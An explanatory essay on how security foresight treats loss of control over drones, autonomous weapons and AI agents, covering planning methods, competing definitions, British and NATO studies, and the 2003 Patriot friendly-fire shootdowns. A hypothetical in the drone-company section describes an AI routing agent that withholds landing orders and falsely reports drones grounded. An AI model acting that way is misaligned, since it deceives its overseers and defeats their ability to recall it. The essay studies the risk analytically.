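# Loss of control over robots and data-driven systems in security foresight

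## What security foresight does and what planners mean by loss of control

Security foresight is the organised study of possible futures to test defence and security plans. Defence ministries, intelligence services and research institutes practise it, looking from a few years to thirty or more years ahead. The results inform decisions about what equipment to buy, how to train people and which developments to watch. Foresight differs from forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is.

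One future these planners study is loss of control, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. The system may be cyber-physical, meaning that networked software directs the physical actions of a machine or installation, such as a drone or a water plant. It may also be data-driven, meaning that its outputs depend on incoming data and on patterns learned from data. Much of the recent writing concerns AI agents, which act to complete a task with limited step-by-step human direction.

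The worry goes back to the early days of computer science, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. Governments took it up much later. The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit signed a declaration that listed "unintended issues of control" among the risks of AI. By the end of 2025, a US Senate bill had defined "loss of control", and the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had publicly raised the same worry. People in these debates often have quite different events in mind.

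### The planner's tools

Wilner (2020), in *Cyber Futures*, treats prediction as impossible and gives foresight the smaller aim of sparing governments strategic surprises, which are events of great consequence that hardly anyone in charge had thought about. Wilner, who has trained Canadian departments in the method, sorts futures into widening groups. The expected future, or baseline, is where present trends lead, and his example is military and security work that continues to rely on human analysts. In a probable future, AI helps those analysts, and in a possible one it directs the operations. The widest group, the "plausible" futures, includes anything people can imagine, such as a world where those who have AI enslave those who lack it.

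That use of "plausible" confuses newcomers because in ordinary speech a plausible event is one that might well happen. A foresight team can call a robot revolt plausible without making any claim about how likely it is. Developments can also move between groups. According to Wilner, autonomous robots went from plausible to probable in 25 years.

Planners use horizon scanning to find developments to study. Gustafson (2022), in *Futures Analysis in the Digital Age*, describes it as a systematic search for threats, risks and opportunities that lie further off than intelligence staff normally look. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, for instance, monitors technologies with a known military use and scans separately for ones that nobody had thought relevant. A scan can establish that a development exists and deserves attention, but it will probably not eliminate surprise, which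 Gustafson regards as unavoidable in intelligence work.

A trend study projects some of these developments into the future. The best-known British example is *Global Strategic Trends*, which the Ministry of Defence's think tank has published since 2003. Its staff review earlier data, look for gaps, draft research papers and consult academics and businesses, while a "red team" challenges their judgements. The outcome matters because the army, navy and air force get money when their plans fit the ministry's agreed picture of future conflict, and some of what they buy, such as an aircraft carrier, may stay in service for 35 years or more. This gives a service that wants a weapon a reason to favour a picture of the future in which the country needs it. A trend study can show how things have been changing and what would follow if those changes continued, but not whether they will continue.

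Planners use the trends to write scenarios, which are invented but plausible accounts of a future, used to test plans and assumptions. Gustafson calls them "essentially fictional", though they are based on facts. If a plan fails in a coherent scenario, planners learn something about the plan, but not how likely the scenario is. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true. A scenario with five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening, has about a 3 per cent chance of happening as written.

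A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. It is good at exposing confusion, such as two ministries each assuming that the other has the power to shut a system down. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes two such exercises. The institute ran them to test its working group's suspicion that policymakers knew little about loss of control, and concluded that there was a real gap in knowledge and perception. The exercises provided evidence about the participants but not about machines, because the organisers had written the machine's behaviour into the script.

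Wargames add an opponent. Each side makes moves, and umpires or written rules decide what each move achieves, so a planner may meet a countermove that nobody on the staff had thought of. The outcome depends on who plays and on what the rules assume. If the rules let a commander recall hijacked drones within an hour, the game can't show whether a real commander could. Games about loss of control have a further weakness, because a person has to play the machine and brings human motives to the role.

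In backcasting, participants start with an imagined future, such as a city whose hospitals have run out of medicine because nobody can control the delivery network, and work backwards to what could have prevented it. The method is useful for finding no-regret measures, which are steps worth taking whichever explanation or future turns out to be true. It cannot show that the events participants trace back would lead to that future, and other events may lead to it too.

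Indications and warning comes from intelligence work and deals with the present. Analysts decide in advance which signs they would expect to see before an attack, such as fuel and field hospitals moving towards a border, and then watch for them. These signs are called indicators, and evidence that one has occurred is called an indication. The institute proposes applying this method to AI, with a list of indicators and graded warning levels. Military analysts can look back on many invasions, and on many build-ups that came to nothing, but there is no such record for AI. The institute itself conceded that hard evidence of the potential for loss of control did not yet exist when it wrote. An indication can therefore show that a worrying behaviour has occurred, but nobody can yet say how often such behaviour comes before a real loss of control.

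### Three definitions

Planners need to define loss of control before they can watch for it. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study that the British government had commissioned. It describes loss of control as a situation in which human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The study also found that governments had no common framework for the problem, and recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition.

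Two months later came the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would oblige developers of the largest AI models to submit them to a testing programme in the Department of Energy, on pain of a fine of at least a million dollars a day. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven branches, any one of which is enough:

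- the system acts against its instructions or programming;
- it deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- it changes operating rules or safety limits without authorisation;
- it works outside its intended scope;
- it pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- it subverts oversight or shutdown;
- it behaves unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity.

The Institute for Security and Technology uses a narrower definition of loss of control, under which an AI system must depart so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo unwanted outcomes. The opening line of the institute's summary is not quite consistent with this, because it counts any departure from authorised limits.

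A hypothetical company illustrates the differences. It flies 400 drones that carry medicines from a depot to clinics in a coastal city. Routing software assigns the flights, while dispatchers watch a map and can press a button to order every drone to land. One windy morning a drone strays fifty metres outside its permitted corridor, and a dispatcher brings it back within a minute.

| | Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Institute for Security and Technology | U.S. Senate bill |
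|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous, general-purpose AI | AI systems | Any AI system, though only developers of the largest models face testing |
| Central condition | Oversight does not adequately constrain the AI | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo outcomes | Any one of seven kinds of misbehaviour |
| Is harm necessary? | Yes, and possibly catastrophic | Unwanted outcomes, of no stated size | Only in the seventh branch |
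| Does the stray drone count? | No | No, except under the looser opening line | Yes, if its software counts as AI |

The bill's broad wording has some merit, because nobody can be certain that a loss of control is irreversible until it is too late to act, and a rule that covers small deviations catches them while the dispatcher can still intervene. But the bill would also have the Department of Energy collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes every loss-of-control scenario, so the figures would mix stray drones with emergencies. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and the bill's definition would not supply one. The definition is better suited to requiring reports than to triggering an emergency response. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grades cases by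 severity instead of setting a single threshold.

All three wordings leave out how long the loss of control lasts. A drone that stops responding to its operator for ninety seconds and then responds again has not escaped control permanently, but it could still injure people if it descended on a crowd during that time.

### Four ways to lose a fleet

The company could lose its drones through a malfunction. Suppose the altimeters are all the same make and begin to read thirty metres too high in a cold spell. The drones descend to compensate and fly into rooftops. Pressing the landing button makes things worse, because each drone slows down only when its altimeter nears zero, and so hits the ground at full speed. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault or weakness affects many machines at once because they share a component or software.

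Another person could also take over the fleet. For example, a thief could use a maintenance engineer's password to lock out the dispatchers and send the drones towards the airport. The drones would still work as their makers intended. Because a person would still control them, the police would have a culprit to look for and the company might have someone to bargain with.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. Suppose the company hands its routing to an AI agent trained to maximise on-time deliveries. Recalling drones lowers the agent's score, so during training it learned ways to avoid recalls. In service, it withholds the dispatchers' landing orders and reports that the drones are on the ground. Although nobody has stolen the drones and no part has broken, the company now has a rogue AI agent, one acting outside anyone's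 control or authority.

The last route to loss of control is slow and involves no disobedience. Over five years, the company lets its software choose the flight paths, then cancel flights in bad weather, then decide which clinics to supply first when stocks run low. It cuts its dispatchers from thirty to two, neither of whom has ever planned a flight path by hand. The landing button still works, but the two dispatchers know they will not press it, because the clinics no longer keep their own stores of medicine and pressing it would leave patients without treatment by evening.

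For the first few minutes, a dispatcher may be unable to tell a bad altimeter from a stolen password or a misaligned agent, because in each case she gives the order and the drones do not land safely. Establishing who or what caused an attack or failure is called attribution, and it matters here because the remedies differ. The company can replace an altimeter or cancel a password, but with a misaligned agent it also has to distrust the agent's own reports, which investigators would normally read first. The gradual handover of decisions calls for measures taken in advance, such as keeping enough dispatchers trained and some medicine stocked at the clinics.

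Planners often use "loss of control" for all of this. The House of Lords Library, following the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, distinguishes two kinds. Passive loss of control occurs when people stop exercising proper oversight because the system is too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust it too much (automation bias), or because they feel they must keep up with competitors who are automating. Active loss of control occurs when a system undermines human control, either because it is misaligned or because somebody designed it to be hard to control. Deliberate design does not fit neatly into any of the four routes. For example, a company might build drones that ignore remote landing orders so that thieves cannot ground them, but its own dispatchers could not ground them either.

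The three definitions cover different cases. A faulty altimeter falls outside RAND's, which concerns general-purpose AI. A theft might meet the Senate bill's, since the drones would be breaking their operators' rules, but the bill also lists the risk of weaponisation by an adversary as a separate kind of incident. The handover is the hardest to classify. It fits RAND's idea of inadequate oversight fairly well, provided the software is general-purpose AI and the consequences are grave enough. It falls outside the institute's definition because managers approved every step and the software stayed within its authorised limits. This exclusion is awkward because the institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually rather than all at once.

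### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in a decision by its place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so no drone takes off until a dispatcher agrees. With a human on the loop, the software launches the drones and a person can supervise and stop them. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the cycle.

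The terms describe formal arrangements, and practice can depart from them. Two dispatchers who supervise 400 drones are on the loop, but they are effectively out of it if a collision develops in four seconds. A dispatcher who must approve a flight every three seconds is in the loop but may soon approve flights without checking them. People also use the labels loosely. The House of Lords Library applies "human-in-the-loop" to safety methods at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour for people to audit. Those people do not approve every action and never see what the monitors miss, so the arrangement is closer to on the loop.

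### MI5's statement of October 2025

On 16 October 2025, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, brought the idea of an AI system that escapes every such arrangement to a wide British audience in his annual threat update in London. Most of *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) dealt with terrorism and with Russia, Iran and China. He said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and that MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iranian-backed plots in a single year.

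Near the end, he turned to AI. He said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use it for propaganda and target reconnaissance, and that his own officers used it to search images and messages. He said MI5 also needed to "scope out" the dangers that "non-human, autonomous AI systems" might one day pose by escaping human oversight and control. He warned against hype and scare-mongering, saying "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and described himself as, on the whole, a tech optimist. AI might never "mean" any harm, but he thought it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause some.

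The passage contains no figures, cases, or explanation of how a system would escape human control. MI5 may know more than it publishes, but here it commits only to studying the subject, which is the purpose of horizon scanning. He had already discussed people who misuse AI, so by loss of control he clearly meant a system that no enemy was directing.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, made the remark sound firmer by citing it as a "warning" when he asked the government in a debate what it was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. In its briefing for that debate, the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed AI systems could not currently undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so. That judgement predates the AI agent break-ins of 2026.

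When McCallum returned to the subject on 13 October 2026, he treated AI as a risk in itself as well as a tool for attackers, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). His greatest worry about misuse was that terrorists might use AI to develop biological weapons, though this had not yet happened, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported that McCallum described himself as "not easy to alarm". McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, which draws on experts from several bodies to separate "the bluster from the realities".

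## British and NATO studies of future warfare

Five months after McCallum first spoke of AI systems that might escape human oversight, the UK Ministry of Defence published *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), a study of the conditions in which British forces might have to fight in 2040. Most of it covers other subjects, from melting sea ice to the power of large companies, and its passages on autonomous machines are short. They mostly describe officers handing decisions to software because it is faster, an enemy corrupting the data it depends on, or one government misreading what another's machines are doing. They hardly mention machines that disobey their owners. The study is not official policy, but the ministry wrote it to inform the people who design Britain's future forces.

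### From five worlds to three kinds of bet

The planners started from five scenarios in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), which looks ahead to 2055. In the first, climate disasters and a new pandemic push states to cooperate. In the second, the present international order survives with strong American support. In the third, China builds a Eurasian bloc that becomes a new order. In the fourth, trade wars end in a devastating regional war, after which economies separate. In the fifth, governments weaken until companies, cities and crime groups take over much of their work.

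Drawing on a horizon scan and on workshops with officials, scientists and foreign partners, the team worked out what each future would mean for defence. It then sorted its findings into three kinds of "bet":

- A good bet is a characteristic that recurs in all five worlds, so force designers should address it directly. One example is that weapons will become more autonomous, precise, rapid and remote.
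- A probable bet appears in many of the worlds, and force designers would be prudent to address it. One is that some states will cede power to private companies.
- A "high impact, low probability" bet is unlikely but would have profound consequences. Planners should either prepare for it or consciously accept the risk of not doing so.

This is sensible, because if a ship would be useful in all five worlds, the ministry can buy it without knowing which world is coming. But the number of invented worlds in which something happens does not measure how likely it is, since the writers may simply have put it in all five.

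That is a particular problem for findings about autonomy. The model behind the five worlds varies how much power states hold and whether they cooperate or compete. It does not vary how fast AI improves or how reliable it is, although the government's civilian AI scenarios vary both. The expectation of more autonomous weapons has therefore held up across five political settings, but it may have been tested under only one assumption about technology. The ministry also does not publish a table showing which findings appeared in which worlds, so outsiders cannot check how it sorted them.

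### The human who only starts the loop

The previous edition of *Global Strategic Trends*, published in 2018, predicted that people would remain central to decisions even if robots did more of the fighting, according to The Independent. In the 2026 study, the UK Ministry of Defence describes armed forces as moving from having a person approve each action to having one supervise, and expects them to go further if AI "verifiably outperforms humans". The next stage would be "human-starting-the-loop", and in some circumstances people would be out of the loop altogether. The ministry does not define "human-starting-the-loop", but it presumably means that a person sets the task and launches the system, then neither approves nor supervises its actions.

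Some of the pressure behind this shift comes from speed. According to the study, constant surveillance and digital links will cut decision cycles from minutes to seconds. At that speed, an officer who must approve every shot delays the defence of her ship, so the navy lets her supervise instead. Once the software makes fewer mistakes than she does, her interventions begin to look like a source of error, and the navy removes those too, leaving her only the decision to switch the system on.

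An officer in that position can prevent the system from doing harm by not starting it. Once she starts it, she can no longer limit or reverse what it does. This is loss of control by the usual definition, even though her superiors authorised every step towards it.

The argument depends heavily on the word "verifiably", but the ministry does not say who would verify the software's performance or against what standard. Peacetime trials are a poor guide to how the software would cope with an enemy trying to deceive it. Better average performance also does not justify giving up the ability to intervene. An autopilot may hold a course better than a pilot, but airlines still want a pilot who can disconnect it. A government could also refuse, as a matter of policy, to let its armed forces hand over decisions that software makes well.

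A less noticed passage suggests that people could also lose the ability to intervene when communications fail. The planners expect widely dispersed units to rely on AI-enabled "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and leaves the method to others. When communications are poor, these units may operate partly or wholly independently. The planners also expect more jamming. If an enemy jammed the link to an uncrewed unit an hour before the two governments agreed a ceasefire, the unit would continue towards the last aim it received, and nobody could tell it to stop. The ministry rightly treats such independence as a form of resilience, but does not discuss how to recall such units.

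### Escalation before a war begins

The study also warns that drone swarms, AI decision aids and autonomous weapons could "overmatch human control over pre-conflict escalation management", meaning that machines might worsen a crisis faster than leaders can calm it. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that the routine presence of uncrewed systems could increase the risk of miscalculation, but does not explain how.

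In one possible sequence, two navies are patrolling the same strait with swarms of drones. Bad weather brings down a few drones on one side, and the rest close up to fill the gaps. The other side's software classifies the new formation as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher state of alert. The duty officer has forty seconds to decide and accepts the recommendation. The first side's software detects the higher alert and makes its own recommendation. By the time the two defence ministers speak, both fleets have missiles ready to fire. The machines have worked as their designers intended and a person has approved each step, but the ministers no longer have time to stop the crisis.

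Peacetime exercises could give some warning of this if planners measured how long officers take to respond to recommendations and how often they reject them. An officer who accepts ninety-nine out of a hundred recommendations, each within a few seconds, is probably not judging them.

A decision aid only gives advice, so it can weaken human control only if people are too hurried or too trusting to question it. The ministry cites no evidence that they would be, although wargames and accidents involving automated weapons bear on the point. It also ignores a counteracting effect. Its planners note that uncrewed systems reduce the danger to their operators, but a government that loses a drone may also find the incident easier to overlook because no crew died.

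### Poisoned data and civilian lookalikes

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which an AI system learns. For example, an enemy might plant thousands of mislabelled images so that a surveillance system learns to mistake fishing boats for missile boats. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it a good bet that attacks on data will be common by 2040. It says that commanders may act on a poisoned system's reports of threats that do not exist, or may discover the poisoning and stop trusting the system. The ministry thinks this loss of trust could disrupt communication between the actors in a crisis, increase errors and cause premature reactions.

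A false alarm could clearly lead to an attack, but it is less clear why distrust of the system would make an officer react too early, since one who doubts an alarm might well wait for a second source. The reason may be fear of surprise. An officer who can no longer rely on the system to warn her of a real attack may decide to fire at the first ambiguous sign. The ministry does not give this explanation, and whether distrust makes an officer more cautious or more aggressive probably depends on how much time she thinks she has.

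An operator can still switch off a poisoned system, and it still follows her orders, but someone else has deprived her of an accurate view of the situation. As a defence, the planners suggest using AI to detect or deceive hostile AI, but they concede that this would make it harder to tell whether a person, a machine or a mixed team had made a given decision.

Civilian machines could mislead commanders even when no enemy is involved. According to the study, "autonomous logistics swarms", commercial satellites and civilian AI agents may produce effects indistinguishable from hostile preparation. If a retailer's driverless lorries converge on a border town before a public holiday, or a company's agents probe thousands of computers for faults, analysts may see the signs they would expect before an attack. Both owners would have full control of their machines, but a foreign government would have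 misinterpreted the activity.

The ministry does not justify the strong word "indistinguishable." To identify a fleet, analysts could call the retailer, and governments could require large autonomous fleets to broadcast an identity. That requirement seems to be a no-regret measure because it would also help after ordinary accidents. But an army could still hide its supplies in a fleet that broadcasts a retailer's name.

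The planners also think that outsourcing to companies compromises state control, and that a company selling a military service could destabilise international security by withdrawing it or attaching conditions. Someone would still control the machines, but in a crisis it may not be the government. The terms of the contract would show this risk long before the crisis.

### Superintelligence and new rules as unlikely bets

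Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence would surpass people at them. In its study, the UK Ministry of Defence calls a move from AGI to superintelligence "feasible by 2040", and a picture caption mentions superintelligence "challenging human control". The study does not explain how that challenge would arise, and it never discusses misalignment.

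In the final lists, the entry on superintelligence has an exclamation mark, which evidently means it is a low-probability bet. Other entries with this mark include one in which states and other actors respect established international law and introduce norms for emerging technology, and one on general space warfare, whose prospects the ministry elsewhere calls uncertain. The weaponisation of space has a different mark and counts as a probable bet.

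Superintelligence can be both feasible and unlikely, but the entry's wording is odd. It describes superintelligence as *replacing* AGI, which implies that AGI would already exist, yet AGI appears in none of the three lists. It is unclear whether the planners consider AGI by 2040 a safe assumption or never examined it. The entry also says that superintelligence would be "differentially adopted", meaning that some would use it and others would not. This is a worry about the balance of power. The list does not address whether those who adopted superintelligence could control it.

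The entry on norms combines two conditions, respect for existing law and the making of new rules, and the planners may doubt one more than the other. *Global Strategic Trends*, published by the UK Ministry of Defence, lists signs that would suggest the world was moving towards each of the five underlying futures. A global agreement on technology regulation is a sign of only one, the future in which shared dangers force states to cooperate. In the future of Chinese influence, China leads on technical standards, and in the one where governments are weak, a network of companies leads on regulation. The planners therefore envisage rules in several futures but do not expect everyone to agree on them.

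A force designer who follows the bets will prepare for more autonomous weapons and not count on international limits. Control would then depend on the safeguards each country builds into its own machines, and no country could be sure which safeguards its opponents had left out. Treating agreed norms as a remote possibility could also make agreement less likely, because if every defence ministry did so, few would train inspectors or prepare negotiating positions.

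### What the trend studies leave out

*Global Strategic Trends* is a much larger project than the study built on it. The UK Ministry of Defence consulted more than 10,000 people and produced over 60 research papers, from which it drew 22 trends. One is that societies and economies will become increasingly automated and dependent on AI. According to the official summary, regulation may struggle to keep pace, putting individuals and societies at growing risk. The summary also notes that ageing East Asian countries may turn to automation to offset a shortage of workers.

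These conditions could lead to a gradual loss of control like the medicine company's, but across a whole country. The summary describes the dependence but does not discuss whether a society could take the work back. In its scenario where governments weaken, states "lose control" in the sense that they can no longer cope with a succession of crises.

The gap is clearest in the 41 signs for the five futures. They include the reform of the UN Security Council, a Russian victory in Ukraine and the number of students at universities in democratic countries. An analyst who watched for all 41 would learn a good deal about the distribution of power, but none of the signs concerns a failure to control an automated system.

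NATO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* is closer to the subject because it deals directly with technology. It identifies six large trends, including the "race for AI and quantum superiority". Its three main judgements on that race concern access to good data, the supply of skilled people, and the need for like-minded countries to pool resources to win. None of the 19 key judgements in the executive summary is about people losing control of AI or autonomous weapons.

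In a later discussion of strategic competition, NATO reports that the spread of AI has led experts to doubt whether traditional crisis communication can deal with the coming risks. A hotline works if the leaders at each end know what their own forces are doing and can still change it. If software has started a response that a leader does not understand, she may unknowingly give a false assurance. NATO does not give this reasoning, but its warning fits the British one about escalation.

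### The case against NATO's method

*A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, published in The Defence Horizon Journal, makes five criticisms of NATO's approach. Three are relevant here: that NATO treats technology as an outside force acting on politics, that it extends present trends in straight lines and so neglects upheavals such as superintelligence, and that it does not explain its methods well enough.

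NATO's text contradicts the first of these. As evidence of NATO's outlook, the critic quotes its judgement that critical technologies "will shape the future of geopolitical competition", but omits the rest of the sentence, where NATO adds that competition will at the same time fuel the development of technology. This is the two-way relationship that the critic accuses NATO of missing.

The criticism that NATO's report projects trends in straight lines is stronger. Its executive summary gives each trend a general direction and offers no alternative futures in which a trend stalls or reverses. The summary mentions shocks, mostly from climate change and economic coercion, but its key judgements do not mention superintelligence. However, the report is meant to complement other foresight work in the alliance, so it need not cover everything itself.

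The critic accepts that NATO names its sources, which are open publications and surveys of experts, but objects that it does not say how many experts it surveyed or how it chose them. These details matter because the executive summary charts respondents' ratings of each trend's impact from 0 to 10. An average from twelve NATO scientists would deserve less weight than one from several hundred specialists inside and outside the alliance. The British planners are open to a similar objection, since they do not show how they sorted their bets.

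The article's footnotes misdate the NATO report to 2023, the year of the previous edition, and one cites a paper on quantum computing in India to support a general claim about foresight methods. Its proposed remedies include cross-impact analysis, which examines how trends affect one another, but better methods help only if analysts use them to examine control of machines. The UK Ministry of Defence used cross-impact analysis and five alternative futures for *Global Strategic Trends*, but none of the 41 signs it produced concerned this.

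### Two futures for 2025, written in 2015

Most of these studies look too far ahead to be compared with events yet, but an older set of scenarios covers a period that has now ended. *The Future of Weaponized Unmanned Systems* (Asano, El-Sayed and colleagues, May 2015) presents two invented histories of the decade to 2025. Its seven authors belonged to Global Governance Futures, a programme for young professionals from China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They started with about 40 factors that might affect the control of armed drones, chose the 15 that seemed most important and uncertain, and used a computer program to find consistent combinations. They called the results potential histories, not predictions.

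The first history describes a divided world. In April 2020 a Chinese military drone loses contact with its operators during a thunderstorm near islands that both China and Japan claim. Its emergency program uses a stored terrain map to find the shortest way home, which takes it through airspace that Japan controls. A Japanese pilot fails to contact the drone and shoots it down. Both countries send ships and aircraft, and war looks close until other governments mediate.

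The story describes a temporary loss of control. The drone follows its instructions exactly, but its operators cannot redirect it for one flight, and the Japanese pilot cannot tell a lost drone from an intruder. The first warning would be the broken link, which only the Chinese operators know about. A hotline for reporting lost drones would pass that warning on, but in the story the two countries have repeatedly failed to set up a crisis-management system.

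In the same history, the United States and the European Union use DefenseNet to fight a terrorist network. The system finds targets and requests human authorisation for each attack. It works well against the terrorists, but its drones also turn up in friendly airspace, about to attack, and some weapons go missing. Officials say they have fixed the faults. Because they have come to rely on the system and voters support it, they keep using it and reject international limits.

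In the second history, thieves and terrorists take over the machines. The worst attack comes in September 2018, when a Pakistani militant group jams the satellite navigation of an autonomous American drone, feeds it false positions (spoofing) and crashes it into the US embassy in Islamabad, killing nineteen people. Because China and Russia have suffered hijackings too, the major powers see a common threat. They agree on a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons in 2020, and a treaty takes effect in December 2025.

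| Invented event | What had happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan shoots down a stray Chinese drone near the disputed islands (2020) | Japan had not shot one down there |
| North Korea claims to have spoofed and landed a South Korean drone (2023) | In October 2024 North Korea displayed the wreckage of a drone that it said the South had flown over Pyongyang |
| A commercial drone with explosives hits the French Socialist Party's headquarters after President Hollande's re-election (2017) | Hollande did not stand again; drones carrying explosives went off near Venezuela's president in Caracas in August 2018 |
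| Militants crash a hijacked American drone into an embassy (2018) | No such attack took place |
| President Hillary Clinton leads the way to a moratorium (2020) | Clinton lost the 2016 election, and there was no moratorium |
| A treaty against fully autonomous weapons takes effect (2025) | UN talks continued without producing a treaty |

The scenarios' assumptions can be compared with later events, although it would be unfair to grade the scenarios as forecasts. Asano and colleagues were right to take cheap commercial drones and jamming seriously, as the war in Ukraine showed, but they put too much weight on hijacking. Three of the four attacks in the second history involve stolen military machines, whereas armed groups in the real decade mostly used drones they had bought, built or received from a friendly government. Islamic State, for example, dropped grenades from modified commercial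 drones over Mosul.

International law over the decade turned out more like that of the divided world, but this does not show that the paper's account of the causes was right. In the second history, the treaty follows a series of hijackings that frighten every major power at once. Those hijackings never happened, so there has been no test of whether they would have led to a treaty.

The method also deserves some suspicion. The table of factors describes enforcement as "certain" in both worlds, including the one where division prevents enforceable treaties. It also shows the political influence of stray and misused drones declining in both worlds, although such drones are central to both stories. These inconsistencies remained even though a computer program had checked the factors for consistency and experts had reviewed the stories.

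The scenario of a stray Chinese drone is more credible than the others because it doesn't depend on a terrorist network or a particular president. Any country that flies drones near a rival's airspace could plan a return route that avoids that airspace and agree in advance on how to report a lost link, and both precautions would be worth taking even if no drone ever strayed.

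## Automated weapons that act faster than their operators

British planners imagine an officer in 2040 who starts an automated weapon and then has no real control over what it does. Something close to this happened in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In the better documented case, the crew had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to do so.

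### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery defends an area with guided missiles. Its computers classify the objects its radar tracks and, according to MIT Technology Review, display the results to the operators as icons on a screen. The battery can also send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically.

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew came to fire at the second aircraft.

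| Stage | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Radar track | The Tornado began its descent towards the base | A return route that took account of where the Patriot batteries stood |
| Classification | The computer matched the descent to an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars | Criteria limited to the missiles Iraq was known to have; the software used very broad ones, covering types from all over the world |
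| Identification | The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer | A working transponder on the Tornado, and the codes the battery needed for a second, unencrypted query |
| Decision | The crew had about a minute | Practice in recognising false alarms, and a full link to headquarters |
| Launch | The missile killed both airmen | A short delay, after which the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft |

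*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had fired within its rules of engagement and blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder. The British board of inquiry agreed that the transponder had failed, probably through a power fault that the cockpit did not display, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The British account is more useful to a planner because some transponders will always fail, and a weapon that may fire when one does needs another safeguard.

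The crew were responsible for that safeguard and could accept or reject the software's conclusion, but they had no independent way to check it. The icon and the lack of an IFF response both pointed to a missile. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

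The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record across the whole war. In the other shootdown, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The board called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and said that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles over thirty days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

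With those numbers, even very reliable software will produce a worrying share of false alarms. If the Patriot's software had misread only one flight in ten thousand, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

The board still judged the Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control, but some had lost the skills this would have required. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an army briefing as saying that crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

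Encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The evidence about the individual causes is less firm. The board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, the data were often too thin to establish exactly what had failed.

### A veto with seconds left

Diplomats and military lawyers use the term "meaningful human control" for the idea that a person should have real influence over a weapon's use of force, but they disagree about what that requires. A NATO research group published a study of the subject in January 2026. According to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the group treats such control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations, and as something that needs attention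 throughout a system's life. The study offers 17 approaches, including technical design, measures to improve situational awareness, and training.

The Tornado case shows why operators need more than a button that stops a launch. The crew had a minute to notice the icon, check IFF and decide whether to believe the result. Asking another unit would have used some of that time. With only ten seconds, they could hardly have asked anyone, and their approval would have added almost nothing to the software's classification.

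The operators also had a reason to fire because the missile might kill them if the icon was right and they waited. Firing would kill somebody else if the icon was wrong, but nothing on the screen suggested that it was. An operator in that position needs a specific reason to refuse, and a general instruction to use her judgement does not give her one.

The people with the most control over the outcome were therefore those who had chosen the classification criteria, planned the return routes and designed the training long before that night. This supports the NATO group's view that human control has to be built in throughout a system's life. The Defense Science Board's proposal for safe return corridors applies the same idea, because a corridor protects an aircraft without requiring anyone to think quickly. It also looks like a no-regret measure, since it would help whether the next fault lay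 in a transponder, the software or a tired crew.

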